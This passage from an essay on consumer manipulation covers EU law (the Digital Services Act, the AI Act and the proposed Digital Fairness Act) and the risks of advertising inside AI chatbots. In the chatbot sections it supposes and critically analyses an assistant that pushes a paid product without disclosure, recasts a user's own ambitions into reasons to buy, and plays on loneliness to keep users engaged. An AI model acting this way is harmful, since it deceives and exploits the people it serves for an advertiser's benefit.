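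A ranking of customers is easier to regulate. An airline might sort its passengers into silver, gold and platinum, and a woman might take a flight she doesn't need in December to stay gold. If she only wants the free lounge, she is responding to an incentive, but if she would feel like a failure as a silver member, the ranking has probably become the standard she judges herself by. A regulator could let the airline keep the lounge but stop it from displaying the ranks, which would have much the same effect as hiding likes on social media.

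A delay can also help distinguish impulse from capture. Someone who cancels an order after three days probably ordered on impulse. Someone who still wants the item a month later may have a good reason or a captured value, and one would have to look at the rest of her life to tell which.

The case for bans is strongest with children, who have had little chance to learn what suits them. Denise absorbed her idea of success as a teenager, and seeing fewer advertisements at fifteen might have helped her more than any labels she saw at thirty.

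### European law in December 2026

Existing European law mostly protects people's ability to make particular decisions. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or data protection law already covers. That 2005 directive bans traders from falsely saying that an offer will last only a very limited time, so it covers the restarting timer.

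The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but only if they distort behaviour and significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The Act's preamble states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

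Most marketing will not meet those conditions. A system that sells someone an extra pair of shoes rarely does significant harm. A person who has openly adopted a standard of success may also be well informed about every purchase she makes to meet it. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes both Acts, and other recent EU digital laws, as narrow by design.

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and would let the Commission fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements. The law is not yet in force. The European Parliament and the Council had not yet taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog described the proposal on 12 November, and the rules would apply only twelve months after the law enters into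 force.

Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative design from platforms to every trader with an online interface, with a blacklist of designs that the Commission could expand. Influencers would have to mark each paid post as an "advertisement" or a "commercial collaboration". Traders could not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal would also ban loot boxes (randomised prizes that some games sell) for minors and let users turn off addictive features. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising doesn't include it.

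These rules would have the most effect on deception and impulse. If they had applied when Denise was fifteen, she would have seen more labels and fewer targeted advertisements, but the influencers could have shown her the same holidays. Knowing from a label who paid for a picture doesn't make the way of life it shows any less attractive.

The off switch could do more about capture if it applied to features such as Tomas's daily streak. But Tomas would still have to want to use it, and by day 400 he was cutting short calls with his mother-in-law to keep the streak. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Meta's figures on hidden like counts support this argument, because they depended heavily on the default setting. Keeping the streak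 off until the user asked for it would be a stronger protection.

Domínguez de Olazábal also reports the impact assessment's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. An estimate in euros can include Tomas's hours and the cost of a bad subscription, but it is much harder to see how it could include the loss to someone who spends her thirties pursuing a standard that doesn't suit her.

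### Advertising inside chatbots

A company can show a labelled advertisement beside a chatbot's reply, or it can let an advertiser's payment influence the reply itself. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test labelled advertisements in ChatGPT, kept separate from the answers. These resemble advertisements on a search page. Paid influence over the reply would be more serious, because the user would think she was getting the advice she asked for.

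Suppose Denise asks a chatbot how to celebrate a promotion. If it suggests a watch without telling her that a watchmaker paid for the suggestion, the company has deceived her. If she mentions a miserable week and an instant-purchase button appears, the company may be exploiting an impulse. The chatbot could also tell her that people at her level usually wear a watch worth a month's salary. A label would disclose the payment, and a one-day wait before purchase might let the impulse pass. But even if she decided against the watch, she could still use the month's-salary standard to judge how well she was doing.

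Crisp's distinction between persuasive and informative advertising is hard to apply to such a conversation. The chatbot can give Denise reasons she can question, so it needn't rely on anything unconscious. If she has told it about her ambitions, it can also present the watch as something she needs to achieve them. She would then have an argument for buying it based on her own stated values, and she might never ask whether those values suited her.

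*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, catalogues chatbot designs that could trick or pressure people into things they might not otherwise do. According to a summary on the Social Science Research Council's website, the researchers gathered hundreds of dark patterns from earlier work on other technologies, kept those relevant to chatbots, and arrived at 37. The list covers both general chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion services such as Replika. Because it comes from a literature review, it shows which patterns could occur in chatbots, not how common they are.

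404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* reports on a study of how chatbots use people's emotions and desire for connection to keep them paying, sharing data and talking. A lonely man who stays for another hour because the chatbot seems sad to see him go may have changed only what he does. It would be different if the app displayed a daily "closeness score" and he began to judge the relationship by it. He might then find his human friends disappointing, since none of them would raise the score.

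Article 25 of the Digital Services Act probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot, because it applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store their users' information and disseminate it to the public. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover such a conversation whenever a trader provides the interface to consumers. The proposal also deals with AI agents that act on people's behalf, but *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well when they use such agents.

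A shopping agent could spare its user countdown timers and flash sales. But the user has to tell it what to look for, and the company that provides the agent can offer a ready-made setting such as "best rated" or "most popular with people like you". Someone who kept the "best rated" setting for years might end up with many highly rated things and very little idea which of them they would have chosen themselves.
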